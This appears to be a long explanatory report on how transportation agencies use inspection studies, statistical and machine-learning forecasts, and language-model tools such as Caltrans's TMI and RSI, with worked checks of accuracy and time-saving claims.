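Campbell, Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Human factors affecting visual inspection of fatigue cracking in steel bridges*, concluded that personal characteristics and environmental conditions explained only a small part of the variation between inspectors. This suggests that an agency cannot remove the differences by choosing inspectors for their experience or eyesight. The inspectors' vision scores barely varied, and more experienced inspectors did slightly worse. An extra hour of inspection raised the chance of finding a given crack by only about four percentage points. With 30 inspectors, the study could easily have missed modest effects, but it should have detected one large enough to explain a range from 22 cracks to 60.

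The researchers recommended that inspectors pass a practical test. They discussed requiring inspectors to find 70% of the cracks, a mark the average inspector in the trial would not have reached. Another option was to set higher pass marks for the types of crack that can quickly break a beam, since a 1-inch crack in a critical weld can matter more than a 3-inch crack elsewhere.

The journal version, *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking*, describes its results as a benchmark "under controlled conditions". The inspectors knew they were being tested and that any specimen might be cracked. Most had seen very few real fatigue cracks. On an ordinary bridge, where an inspector may go years without finding one, attention probably slips and the detection rate may be lower. However, the inspector may know where the bridge has cracked before, and can return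 with better equipment to check a suspicious mark.

### Drones and corroded steel

Researchers also used Purdue's specimens to test drone inspection. Four inspectors examined the specimens with a drone, and 19 others later looked for cracks in the videos at a desk. *Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) found that crack detection was comparable to that in the 30 hands-on inspections, but the hands-on inspections were more accurate. Performance again varied a lot between inspectors. Only four people flew the drone, so the test can't show how well drone inspectors perform in general.

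An earlier test in Idaho showed that cracks can be much harder to photograph on a working bridge than in a laboratory. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Augmented Bridge Inspection Feasibility Study* (Dorafshan, Maguire and colleagues, 2017) reports that the drone could photograph a known crack in the laboratory from 20 to 25 centimetres away. At the bridge, gusts forced it to stay at least 75 centimetres from the steel, and fast-moving water interfered with the sensors that kept it steady. The photographs showed the marker lines that earlier inspectors had drawn around the known cracks, but not the cracks themselves. Drones and cameras have improved since then.

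Inspectors and engineers also disagree about damage that everyone can see. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell had five inspectors examine a badly corroded piece of a truss and four engineers calculate its load rating (the weight it can safely carry). The inspectors recorded the piece's remaining thickness in very different ways, and the engineers differed in how they read the inspection reports and applied the design code.

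Similar errors can occur on a bridge in use. After the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed in 2022, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2024) found that the bridge's load ratings had been inaccurate and that inspectors had not identified all of its fracture-critical members, the steel parts whose failure would probably bring down a span.

### The fracture that inspectors missed for years

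On May 11, 2021, inspectors checking the cables of the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis, found a fracture-critical steel girder broken most of the way through. Authorities closed the bridge that day and fully reopened it on August 2. Repairs and inspections cost $10 million.

The engineering firm that had carried out FHWA's 2001 trial examined the broken steel. Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, traced the fracture to two cracks, 6¾ and 8 inches long, that formed inside a weld when the manufacturer repaired it. Neither crack reached the outer surface at first, but the steel between and around them later broke, leaving a visible crack. It probably appears in a kayaker's 2016 photograph and definitely appears in drone video from May 2019. By then it ran through all but 6½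 inches of a plate about 32 inches high, and the rest of the plate broke some time later.

Arkansas's DOT inspected the bridge every year. The agency investigated and found, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that one inspector had missed the crack in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and another in 2018. The crack was roughly two feet long, far longer than any in Purdue's trial. If each inspection had an independent 90% chance of finding it, the chance of five misses in a row would be about 1 in 100,000.

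But the inspections weren't independent. The agency changed the lead inspector on paper while the same person kept examining the same spans, and managers didn't act on colleagues' concerns about that person's work. The inspector, whom the agency dismissed, blamed safety problems with the inspection equipment, but the agency rejected that explanation, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. Whichever account is right, a detection curve from close-up inspections doesn't apply when an inspector doesn't examine the steel closely.

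In ARDOT's *2021 Annual Report*, the agency's chief engineer called the failure "a very isolated event" and said one employee had not done the job. That account is hard to reconcile with the second inspector's miss in 2018 or the management failures the agency itself identified. FHWA's review of the inspection program found no compliance problems, even though the agency had missed a two-foot crack. The review produced 18 recommendations and 18 commendations, according to *I-40 Mississippi River Bridge*, a presentation by the agency's director (Tudor, 2022).

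An ultrasound test in 1982 had also made a later check less likely. Ultrasound can reveal cracks inside steel, but the contractor found a tiny flaw in the weld and missed both large cracks, possibly because the repaired weld was wider than the area scanned. In 2011, FHWA advised states to test welds in this type of steel unless they had already done so. UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) explains that this advice did not require a new test because the weld had been tested in 1982.

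The drone video is the best argument here for using software as a second check, because it showed a large crack two years before anyone closed the bridge, and a crack detector might have flagged it. But Kalla (2021), in *Non-Destructive Testing of Fracture Critical Members Fabricated from AASHTO M244 Grade 100*, an FHWA memorandum, reports that tests after the closure found cracking that visual inspection could not detect in 12 other welds. Image-recognition software could not have found that cracking either. FHWA ordered states to test similar welds across the country.

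### What "as good as a human" should mean

In Purdue's trial, the average inspector found 65% of cracks, the best found 86% and the worst found 31%. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that a system that finds 65% of cracks matches the average inspector, even though it would miss many that the best inspector would find. An agency should first ask which inspectors the system would replace or assist, and how many false alarms it raises at that detection rate.

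A fair trial would also test the system and the inspectors on the same specimens and report results by crack length and type. A 95% detection rate against labels drawn on photographs can't be compared with the 65% of cracks that inspectors found in Purdue's specimens. Because inspectors miss cracks, it is easier for software to match them, but that isn't evidence that any particular system does.

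Software can help inspectors even if it finds no more cracks than they do. Suppose an inspector and a detector each find 65% of cracks. Together they find about 88% if their misses are independent, but still only 65% if they miss the same cracks. All 30 inspectors in Purdue's study missed the same three cracks, which would almost never happen if their misses were independent. This suggests that some cracks are hard for everyone to find. An agency therefore needs to know how many cracks the software can find that its inspectors miss. The 88% figure also assumes that the inspector searches just as carefully when the software has found nothing.

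Crack trials also leave out much of an inspector's work. An inspector can feel whether a bolt is loose, hear an unusual noise as a truck crosses, or notice that a river has begun to wash away the ground around a support. Little is known about how reliably inspectors do this, and FHWA's trial gives some reason for doubt. Many inspectors, when asked about the bridge in front of them, did not mention important features such as its fracture-critical members. But the people who discovered the Interstate 40 fracture had come to inspect the cables, and software that checked only the cables would not have reported the broken girder.

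## Prediction: forecasting deterioration, crashes and costs

An inspector's rating describes a bridge's current condition, but an agency has to plan its spending years ahead. It needs to estimate how many bridges will be in poor condition in ten years, what the repairs will cost and where crashes are likely. Engineers made such forecasts with ordinary statistics for decades before machine learning became popular, so the value of a newer model depends on how much it improves on those methods.

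### A chain of yearly chances

Most deterioration models for bridges and pavements are Markov models, according to *FedAvg-Based CTMC Hazard Model for Federated Bridge Deterioration Assessment* (2026). A Markov model sorts assets into a few conditions and assigns assets in each condition a fixed yearly chance of dropping to the next one down.

Take 1,000 bridges that are all in good condition. Suppose that each year 5% of the good bridges become fair and 8% of the fair ones become poor, and that nobody repairs anything. After one year, 950 are good and 50 are fair. In the second year about 48 more good bridges become fair, and 4 of the 50 fair ones become poor. Repeating the same step gives these totals:

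| Year | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 902 | 94 | 4 |
| 5 | 774 | 191 | 35 |
| 10 | 599 | 274 | 127 |

After ten years about 60% of the bridges are good, 27% fair and 13% poor. Calculated directly, the share still good after n years is 0.95^n, the share in fair condition is 0.05 × (0.95^n − 0.92^n) ÷ 0.03, and the rest are poor.

The agency estimates the two rates from its own records. If inspectors returned to a fair bridge after a year in 2,000 cases, and found that it had become poor in 160 of them, the rate is 8%. If the true rate is 10%, the agency will have 151 poor bridges instead of 127, and at an assumed $3 million per repair it will be $72 million short. If the true rate is 16%, about 21% of the bridges will be poor, and the shortfall will be over $240 million.

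When forecasting the condition of a single bridge, an error in the starting condition matters more than an error in the deterioration rate. A bridge that starts in good condition has a 13% chance of being in poor condition ten years later. If the bridge was actually in fair condition and the inspector rated it too high, which happens quite often, the chance is 57%.

The model also doesn't account for how long a bridge has been in its current condition, so the 8% applies equally to a bridge that became fair last year and to one that has been fair for fifteen years. Some versions do account for this, and agencies can also use separate rates for different kinds of bridge. But five materials, four levels of traffic and four climates make 80 groups, so 1,000 bridges would average about a dozen per group, which is too few to estimate a rate.

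Repairs complicate the records further, because a repaired bridge can look newer than it is. The Illinois Center for Transportation's *Bridging the gap* describes two programs that researchers built for Illinois's DOT to deal with this. One covers bridges that have had major renewal work, and the other covers bridges that have had only minor work, such as painting, or none. The rates also need updating. Florida's transportation department (FDOT) changed how its inspectors record the condition of bridge parts, then had researchers recalibrate the deterioration models in its standard software. That project ran until July 2025.

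### A neural network for Iowa's pavements

Machine learning can avoid the problem of small groups because one model can learn from every asset, without dividing them into groups first. The model can estimate the combined effect of age, traffic, material and weather.

The Iowa comparison mentioned earlier tested this on roads. Iowa's DOT scores pavement from 0 to 100 by combining measurements of cracking, roughness and either ruts or uneven joints. It forecasts the score by fitting a separate curve to the history of each stretch of road. In *Use of Deep Learning to Study Modeling Deterioration of Pavements* (2020), researchers instead trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network on records from 1998 to 2018. An LSTM processes a sequence in order and learns how much weight to keep on earlier values. The researchers compared the two methods on 210 stretches.

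| Pavement | Typical error, Iowa's curves | Typical error, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 16.2 points | 12.2 points |
| Composite (asphalt over concrete) | 18.5 points | 13.8 points |
| Concrete | 17.2 points | 12.5 points |

The network's errors were about a quarter smaller than those of Iowa's curves. The curves also tended to forecast better road conditions than the agency later measured, which would lead it to budget too little.

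A 12-point error is still large. Iowa rates a road as fair if it scores from 51 to 75. If the errors are normally distributed, about a third of the roads forecast at 63, the middle of that range, will turn out to be good or poor. The network also predicted cracks in concrete less accurately than the curves did, with an error of 27 points against 20.

The older method may also have been an unusually weak baseline. For ruts in asphalt, Iowa's curves were far less accurate than predicting the average for every road. A well-fitted curve should not do that, especially since the researchers tested the curves on the same readings they used to fit them, which is an easier test than the network had. Better curves might have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two methods.

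Repairs also complicated this study because Iowa often had no record of minor maintenance. The researchers discarded stretches whose scores rose by more than about ten points, assuming a crew had worked on them, but unrecorded work in the remaining data still affected the model. An agency can't leave the discarded roads out of its budget, so it should expect larger errors than the study found.

### Bridges in Connecticut and Colorado

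Every state reports its bridge ratings to the National Bridge Inventory, a federal database, and researchers have trained many models on it. Samsami and Khajehdehi (2026), in *Cognitive Agents for Bridge Inspection Prioritization*, used it to test whether complex models rank bridges better than simple ones. They gave each method the 2021 records of about 3,400 Connecticut bridges, then checked the rankings against inspectors' ratings up to 2025.

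The first method was an index that an engineer could calculate by hand as a weighted sum of condition, recent change, age and traffic. The second was a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. The third was a language model that received each bridge's record and passages from inspection standards, and returned a priority score and written reasons. The scores below give the probability that a method ranked a bridge that deteriorated above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

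| What happened by 2025 | Share of bridges | Simple index | Machine learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any main part lost a point or more | 24.6% | 0.476 | 0.594 | 0.471 |
| The deck lost a point or more | 11.1% | 0.472 | 0.615 | 0.471 |
| The bridge became poor | 2.2% | 0.709 | 0.521 | 0.705 |

Machine learning was modestly better at predicting the loss of a point, while the simple index was clearly better at predicting which bridges would fall into poor condition. The paper's conclusion gives 0.68 and 0.83 for machine learning, but those figures contradict its table of results.

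The index probably did well on the last outcome because a bridge rated 5 has to lose only one point to become poor, while a bridge rated 8 has to lose four. Current condition is much less useful for predicting a one-point drop, which happened to about a quarter of bridges whether they started at 5 or at 8. Samsami and Khajehdehi suspect that many of those drops reflect a change of inspector. The machine-learning model's training data also included only about 74 bridges that became poor, and the researchers did not tune the model exhaustively, so a better one may exist.

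Even the index would be of limited help to an agency. If the agency had time to look at 300 bridges early, choosing them at random would catch about seven of the 74 that became poor, and using the index would catch 12. The language model's top 300 included only five, although its overall score was almost the same as the index's. One possible reason is that many of those 300 were already rated poor, so they couldn't become poor.

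CDOT, Colorado's transportation department, paid for a complete forecasting tool. Researchers at the University of Colorado Denver trained eight types of model on the state's bridge, traffic and weather records. They split each bridge's history wherever its rating jumped, treating the jump as a repair, and penalized forecasts that were higher than the inspectors' rating. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Incorporate Real-World Repair Events When Training Deep Learning Models* (2026) recommends accounting for repairs because ignoring them adds noise and bias. However, a rating can also jump because an inspector was more generous, and this method would count that as a repair.

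The report's headline figure is an average error reduction of 69%, but most of that came from removing unhelpful variables. For linear regression, the simplest model, removing them cut the error on bridge decks by 99%. That implies a starting error of roughly 40 points on a scale with a maximum of 9, so the original model was probably faulty. The treatment of repairs and the penalty together cut the error by a more believable 13%.

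With both in place, the best neural network had a typical error of 0.32 points for decks and 0.25 for substructures, the supports under the bridge. Linear regression had typical errors of 0.41 and 0.26, so the neural network was only slightly more accurate for substructures.

The eight models did not include the simplest forecast, which is that every rating will stay the same. That forecast is hard to beat because ratings change slowly. If one deck in ten changes by a point in a given year, predicting no change gives a root-mean-square error of 0.32 (the square root of 0.1). Colorado's best deck model had the same error, but whether it beats the no-change forecast depends on how often Colorado's ratings actually change and how far ahead the model was forecasting.

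The report's recommendation that agencies adopt the tool doesn't show that engineers use it to choose repairs. Egge and colleagues found no state that had widely adopted such models, and TxDOT still listed predictive asset management as a goal in January 2026. Australia and New Zealand were at a similar stage a few years earlier. Austroads, the two countries' association of road agencies, describes a trial in *Expanding the use of machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2022) in which a model learned to reproduce engineers' choices of road treatment. Austroads called the results promising but not ready for daily use.

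### What a road will cost

Cost forecasts are easier to test because agencies learn the actual price when contractors bid or finish the work. Wisconsin's DOT used to estimate the cost of pavement projects from lookup tables. Egge and colleagues report that a machine-learning model their own firm built reduced the average percentage error by 30%. The DOT chose an interpretable model, whose workings an engineer can follow, over more advanced methods.

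The 30% reduction is relative to the earlier error, not the final cost, so an average error of 40% could have fallen to 28%, or one of 20% to 14%. The consultants also put the improvement at $850 million less error over Wisconsin's ten-year program, which is not the same as saving $850 million. If an agency overestimates one project by $1 million and underestimates another by the same amount, its total error is $2 million but its budget still balances. Better estimates help an agency schedule projects, but they save money only if they lead to better decisions.

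Percentage error also has no upper limit when an estimate is too high, but it stops at 100% when an estimate is too low. For a project that costs $1 million, an estimate of zero is off by 100%, while an estimate of $3 million is off by 200%. A model chosen only for its low percentage error will therefore tend to estimate low, and an agency that already struggles with overruns should check separately for this bias.

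*Forecasting Highway Maintenance Cost at the Early Stage Using Machine Learning* reports an average error of 18.5% when predicting costs from only what the Georgia DOT knows early in a project. The researchers divided projects from 2017 to 2021 into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. If they mixed the years, as is usually done, the model could learn from 2021 prices before estimating a 2019 project. A planner estimating a 2022 project had no later prices to draw on, and the test would not have captured the effect of a sudden rise in asphalt prices.

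Texas is still developing its own tool, which will combine past bids with current commodity prices. Montana's DOT has used a spreadsheet-based neural network for two years to estimate how long highway contracts will take, and has adjusted it as projects finish.

### Why last year's crashes mislead

Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so an agency that looks for dangerous junctions by ranking them by crash total will also pick out some that only had an unlucky year.

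If 1,000 junctions are equally dangerous, each averaging two crashes a year, about 53 of them will have five or more crashes this year by chance alone. Those 53 will average 5.4 crashes this year and about two next year. If the agency installs new signs at all 53, crashes there will fall by about 63%, even if the signs do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Some results that agencies report for AI could include this effect. Nevada used software to look for traffic patterns that often precede crashes, so that the state could position troopers and warning signs in advance. Egge and colleagues report an 18% drop in primary crashes during the pilot. If Nevada chose the pilot roads after an unusually bad period, crashes would probably have fallen somewhat without the software. Comparing the pilot roads with similar roads that had an equally bad period but no software would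 help separate the software's effect from that expected decline.

Safety engineers correct for luck by combining a junction's own record with the number of crashes expected at junctions like it. They first fit a model to many junctions, using features such as traffic volume and the number of lanes. Then they take a weighted average:

estimate = w × expected + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1 ÷ (1 + k × expected)

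The number k measures how much the real danger varies among junctions with similar recorded features. Suppose the model expects 4 crashes in three years, the junction had 10, and k is 0.25. Then w is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 4), or 0.5, and the estimate is 7 crashes. The junction is probably more dangerous than others like it, but less dangerous than its crash record alone would suggest.

The weight shifts toward the junction's own record as evidence builds up. If the same junction continues at the same rate for twelve years, the model's expected number is 16 crashes and the recorded number is 40. Now w is 0.2, and the estimate is 8.8 crashes per three years, much closer to the recorded rate of 10. This method, called empirical Bayes, is well established and needs no AI. Machine learning can replace the model that supplies the expected number, but the estimate should still use the junction's own record.

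### Roads where nobody has crashed yet

Crash records are a poor guide to the risk at any one site on a quiet road. If a state has 5,000 rural curves and 50 serious crashes on them each year, the average curve has one every hundred years. A curve ten times as dangerous still has a 74% chance of going three years without a serious crash.

Agencies can score the crash risk of road locations from their features, whether or not anyone has crashed there. For curves, an analyst uses data from all of them to estimate how the crash rate varies with sharpness, shoulder width, traffic and lighting, then scores each curve on its own features. California's DOT uses risk scores in its safety platform. Hawaii's DOT works with Google Cloud and the mapping company CARTO to map where crashes are likely and estimate how much raised crosswalks or rumble strips would help.

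Other systems count events that are more common than crashes. Detroit uses video software to detect near misses at junctions, and TxDOT has used phone data to find places where drivers brake hard. These data arrive much faster than crash reports. But a busy junction where drivers brake hard and stop in time may be safer than a quiet one where they don't brake at all, so an agency needs to check that places with more near misses later have more crashes.

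The same check works for risk scores. The agency builds the score from crashes up to, say, 2021, ranks all the curves, and counts the serious crashes from 2022 to 2024. Suppose there were 150, and 45 happened on the 500 curves with the highest scores. That is three times what chance would give, but ranking the curves by traffic volume alone puts 38 of the crashes in the top 500. The complex score may still be better, but a difference of seven crashes could easily be luck.

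TxDOT is researching AI that would fill in blank fields in its crash records, so some of the data could themselves be predictions. Anyone who later trains a crash model on those records should know which entries a police officer wrote and which the AI supplied, or the new model will partly learn to reproduce the AI's predictions.

### Why reading a forecast does not test it

In the Connecticut study, a licensed bridge engineer reviewed the language model's explanations for 100 of its scores without knowing what later happened to the bridges. The engineer rated 98 of the explanations good or excellent, but the model's ranking was no better than chance at predicting which bridges would lose a point. The explanations cited sensible factors, such as age and condition, but these did not predict that outcome.

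The review did find real faults. The engineer thought the model gave too little weight to scour, the washing away of ground around a bridge's foundations, and noticed that the records had no repair history. An expert can spot faults like these by reading a forecast, but finding out how often the forecasts are right requires comparing many of them with what happened.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is difficult when the agency acts on the forecasts. Suppose a model predicts that 100 bridges will be in poor condition within five years, and 70 of them would be without repairs. The agency repairs the 80 that look most urgent, and 8 of the other 20 end up in poor condition. An auditor who counts all 100 bridges will conclude that the model was right 8% of the time instead of 70%. Counting only the unrepaired bridges gives 40%, which is also too low because the agency left the least urgent ones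 until last.

Training the next version of the model on the same records can make its predictions worse. If crews nearly always repair bridges with badly corroded beams, a model trained on the ratings alone may learn that corroded beams lead to better ratings. Bridges whose repairs were delayed for an unrelated reason, such as a contractor going out of business, would give a fairer test, but there are few of them, and no agency should delay an urgent repair to create more.

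Sometimes the outcome treated as true is itself an estimate. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) describes an early attempt to predict the remaining life of bridge decks. The researchers had no observed remaining lives, so they calculated them with a deterioration model. The predictions had low accuracy, reportedly because the deterioration model was inadequate.

### Testing forecasts on the past

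An agency can test a ten-year forecast without waiting ten years. It can train a model on records up to 2015, have it forecast the 2025 ratings, and compare the forecast with the actual ratings. The agency must not use any data recorded after 2015 to choose the model's variables, train it or make the forecast. Bridges repaired between 2015 and 2025 need separate treatment, for the reasons above.

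Many studies use an easier test, holding back a random share of the records to check the model's predictions. Colorado's researchers held back 30%, apparently without separating earlier years from later ones. A random split can show that a model works on unfamiliar bridges, but not that it will still work if trucks get heavier, winters change or inspectors get a new manual.

The agency should run at least one simple method through the same test as the model. For bridge ratings, that could be a forecast of no change or the Markov chain the agency already uses. For crashes, it could be a forecast based on traffic volume, and for costs, the old lookup table. Without this comparison, an error of 0.32 rating points sounds excellent even if the model does no better than a forecast of no change.

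A budget forecast also needs good calibration, meaning that predicted chances match how often things happen. If a model gives each of 500 bridges a 20% chance of becoming poor, about 100 should do so. A count between 83 and 117 could easily be chance if the bridges deteriorate independently. A count of 150 would mean that the model underestimates the risk and the repair budget is too small. Agencies can test cost ranges in a similar way. SCDOT, South Carolina's transportation department, sponsored a spreadsheet tool, based on more than 325 projects, that can give a probabilistic estimate as well as a single figure. If such a tool's ranges should contain the final cost 80% of the time, the agency can count how often they do.

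To choose which bridges to repair, an agency needs a model that ranks them by risk, and a calibrated model may not do that. A model that gave every bridge in Connecticut a 2.2% chance of becoming poor would have been perfectly calibrated over those four years, but the state couldn't have used it to decide where to send a crew. A model can also rank bridges well while putting every chance too high, which would inflate a budget based on its forecasts.

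These tests also show how much accuracy an agency would lose by choosing a model its engineers can follow. The loss was substantial in Iowa, where the neural network's errors were about a quarter smaller. In Colorado it ranged from considerable for decks to almost none for substructures, and in Connecticut the simple index better predicted which bridges would become poor. Where the difference is small, the interpretable model is usually the better choice, because an engineer can trace a strange forecast to a wrong rating or a missing repair.

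An engineer approving a single forecast can at least change the inputs and run it again. In the chain at the start of this section, changing one bridge's rating from good to fair raises its ten-year chance of being poor from 13% to 57%. If that rating is in any doubt, the agency would learn more from a second inspection now than from further work on the model.

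## Generated text: safety reports, answers to engineers and draft rules

Engineers at transportation agencies spend much of their time looking things up. Before they can decide what to do about a dangerous junction, they need its crash records, traffic counts and layout, as well as the design standards that apply to it. Some agencies now use language models to collect this material and write a first draft. California's Department of Transportation (Caltrans) has two of the best-documented systems. The most ambitious plan is at the U.S. Department of Transportation, where officials want to use Google's Gemini model to draft federal regulations.

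### From a question to a cited answer

A language model on its own has no access to last month's crash data, and the design manual it was trained on may be an old edition. Agencies deal with this through retrieval, in which they fetch documents or data and give them to the model to base its answers on.

Caltrans's Traffic Mobility Insights (TMI) works this way. The agency's head of traffic operations and a manager from Accenture, the consulting firm that developed TMI with Caltrans, described its design in a 2026 talk. Databricks, whose data platform TMI runs on, published the transcript.

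Suppose an engineer asks how many crashes happened on a ten-mile stretch of highway last year, and what Caltrans's guidance recommends there. A controlling program breaks the question into parts and passes each part to an agent, a program that handles one kind of task. One agent turns the first part into a database query that specifies a table, a stretch of road and a range of dates. The database returns the number of crashes. Choosing the right table takes care, because TMI has 184 tables with about 5,200 columns.

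The second part of the question requires a search of the manuals. Systems like this usually divide manuals into short passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and measures how close it is to each passage. A common formula is:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list and p is the passage's. The software calculates q · p by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. |q| and |p| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and a passage at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

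The language model then receives the question, the number from the database and the highest-scoring passages. It writes an answer from them, with links to the sources.

### Wrong answers that look right

An error at any of these steps can produce an answer that looks normal, even when the data comes from an official database. For example, the head of traffic operations pointed out in the talk that the California Highway Patrol's "incidents" include a mattress on the road. An agent that counts incidents instead of crashes might return 410 when the right answer is 96. An engineer who knows the road would probably notice. But if the agent uses the right table and counts only the northbound lanes, it might return 51, which few people would question.

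Reading the query is the surest way to catch such errors. The Accenture manager presented it as an advantage that staff can ask for an analysis in plain English and no longer need specialist mapping skills. That gives far more people access to the data, but those who can't read the query have no way to tell that it left out the southbound lanes.

The software that searches the manuals may retrieve an outdated rule, because its similarity score measures only how well a passage matches the question. If the old and new versions of a rule differ by a single number, they will score almost the same. An agency can prevent this by removing old editions. The software may also retrieve a rule without its exceptions, which is harder to prevent. For example, a manual may require 30 feet of clear ground beside a road and list exceptions for steep slopes four pages later.

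A citation can also lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence. California's publications show how easily this could happen. The California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), an award nomination for Caltrans's two systems, says that one in four of the state's fatal or serious-injury crashes involves someone walking or cycling. The State of California's *Vulnerable roadway users safety project*, a web page about one of the systems, gives the figure as about 25% of all crashes. The same page later changes it to one in four serious crashes among vulnerable road users, which makes little sense because pedestrians and cyclists make up most of that group. A model that retrieved this page could repeat either mistake with a working link, and a reviewer who saw "25%" on the page might well approve it.

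Fabrication is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a reference to a clause that doesn't exist. It is especially likely when the search finds nothing relevant and the model answers anyway. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the lawyer Jordan Ascher suggests asking the same question more than once, because differences between the answers reveal uncertainty. Repeating the question should expose many invented clauses, since they will probably change from one attempt to the next, but it won't expose an outdated manual that the software retrieves every time.

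Ordinary software can check that every cited clause exists and that every number in the answer matches a query result. A person still has to judge whether each clause supports the sentence that cites it and whether the query was the right one.

### Traffic Mobility Insights

TMI combines seven statewide databases covering traffic volumes and speeds, crashes, lane closures, weather, Highway Patrol incidents, roadside equipment and the highway network. It also searches nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents. According to the nomination, engineers can query 33 billion records and get most answers in under 45 seconds. *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (California Governor's Office, 2025) identifies the underlying AI as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

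The nomination describes TMI as a production system, not an experiment, and dates its launch to August 2025. The Accenture manager, however, called the August release a minimum viable product with just 80 users. In October, slides from Caltrans (2025) still labelled both of its platforms proofs of concept. Preston (2025) also wrote in *Innovations in Transportation*, a memo to the state's transportation commission, that Caltrans was "piloting" them. Caltrans has since trained hundreds of engineers to use TMI.

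The only accuracy figure in the nomination is 95%, for detecting delays at individual measuring stations. It does not measure whether TMI chooses the right table, retrieves the current manual or cites a passage that supports its answer. Like the accuracy of Missouri's median map, the figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of detection, because if delays are rare, software that never reported one would also score well. On a route with 40 stations, if the errors are independent, TMI will be wrong about two stations on average and has only a 13% chance of being right about all 40.

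In the talk, the head of traffic operations said that a congestion report that used to take close to 1,000 staff hours now takes two seconds. Much of that gain probably comes from putting the data in one place. A language model usually needs more than two seconds to write a detailed report, but a database can fill in a standard set of tables that quickly. If so, conventional reporting software could have saved much of that time once Caltrans had connected its databases, without any risk of fabrication. The two seconds also don't include any time staff spend checking the report.

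The language model probably helps more with questions about the manuals, some of which run to 2,000 pages. The head of traffic operations used to need two hours to research and answer a simple engineering question by email, and recently answered one in under ten minutes. That is enough time to open the cited page and read the paragraphs around it, but not to search other manuals for exceptions.

TMI's data can also be out of date, because some sources update every 25 minutes and others only once a day. This hardly matters for a congestion report, but Caltrans also promotes TMI for planning evacuation routes during wildfires and earthquakes, when a road that closed ten minutes ago could still appear open.

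### Road Safety Insights and its 560 drafts

Caltrans's second platform, Road Safety Insights (RSI), generates digests, summaries of a location's data that engineers use to start a safety investigation. It focuses on people walking and cycling. Caltrans (2024) announced the first test contracts for its AI projects, with vendors including Deloitte and INRIX. The Governor's Office later reported that Deloitte had used Gemini for the safety project.

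RSI draws on more than 30 datasets, including crash records, pedestrian and bicycle counts, demographic data and the locations of schools and hospitals. It also uses AI to analyze satellite and street-level photographs. Agents interpret the engineer's request, retrieve the data, map the risks and draft the text, using risk scores that Caltrans engineers developed. The digest suggests safety improvements and cites the department standards behind them. One digest can therefore combine a detection, a prediction and a generated recommendation, so an error in the detection can lead to a wrong recommendation. If a street-level photograph is older than a crosswalk, for example, RSI might recommend building a crosswalk that is already there.

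RSI launched on November 1, 2025. In its first two weeks, nearly 60 engineers across all 12 Caltrans districts entered 1,161 prompts and generated 560 draft digests. The California Department of Technology says a digest takes 20 to 30 hours to compile by hand. It multiplied that by 560 to estimate that RSI had saved 11,200 to 16,800 hours of work.

RSI can't have saved that much of the engineers' time, because sixty people working full time have only about 4,800 working hours in two weeks. If they had done nothing else, they could have compiled between 160 and 240 digests by hand, so at least 320 of the drafts would not have existed without RSI. The real saving must be well below 4,800 hours, since the engineers have other duties and need time to check the drafts. If each of them would normally have compiled one digest in those two weeks, RSI saved at most 1,200 to 1,800 hours.

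Some of the 560 drafts were probably experiments, because people trying out a new tool may generate several drafts for the same junction. The estimate of 20 to 30 hours may also be high. An engineer quoted in the nomination remembers spending "a couple of days" collecting the data, which is about 16 hours.

The additional drafts may still be valuable because an engineer who once had time to examine one location can now look briefly at nine and choose which to investigate properly. To measure this benefit separately from saved labour, Caltrans would have to find out whether the drafts led engineers to more dangerous locations or better repairs.

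Each engineer had about nine drafts to check. The next table shows how long that would take with each of three kinds of check. The times for the first two are assumed.

| Kind of check | Time per draft | Time for nine drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft and judge whether it makes sense | 15 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Compare the draft with 30 sources, at 5 minutes each | 2.5 hours | About 23 hours |
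| Compile the digest again by hand | 20 to 30 hours | 180 to 270 hours |

The second kind of check would take more than a quarter of an engineer's time over the two weeks, which is feasible and much quicker than compiling the digests by hand. The engineer would catch a crash total that doesn't match the database, but could easily miss a relevant record that RSI never retrieved. Finding such a record would require repeating at least part of the original search.

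According to the nomination, staff review every output before it informs a decision. That could be true even if nobody checked most of the 560 drafts, since many may never have informed one. The nomination doesn't describe the review or report how many mistakes the reviewers found, and California does not appear to have published an error rate for the drafts.

Even a low error rate would matter, because a digest contains many separate claims. If each digest makes 40 factual claims, and each claim has an independent 99% chance of being right, about a third of digests will contain at least one false claim. Across 560 drafts, that would mean about 224 false claims, spread over about 185 of them.

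Caltrans could measure the error rate directly. It could choose 30 locations at random, have engineers compile digests for them without seeing RSI's drafts, and compare the two versions. By the state's figures, this would take 600 to 900 hours, a small fraction of the time it says RSI saved in two weeks. The comparison would also show what RSI finds that engineers miss.

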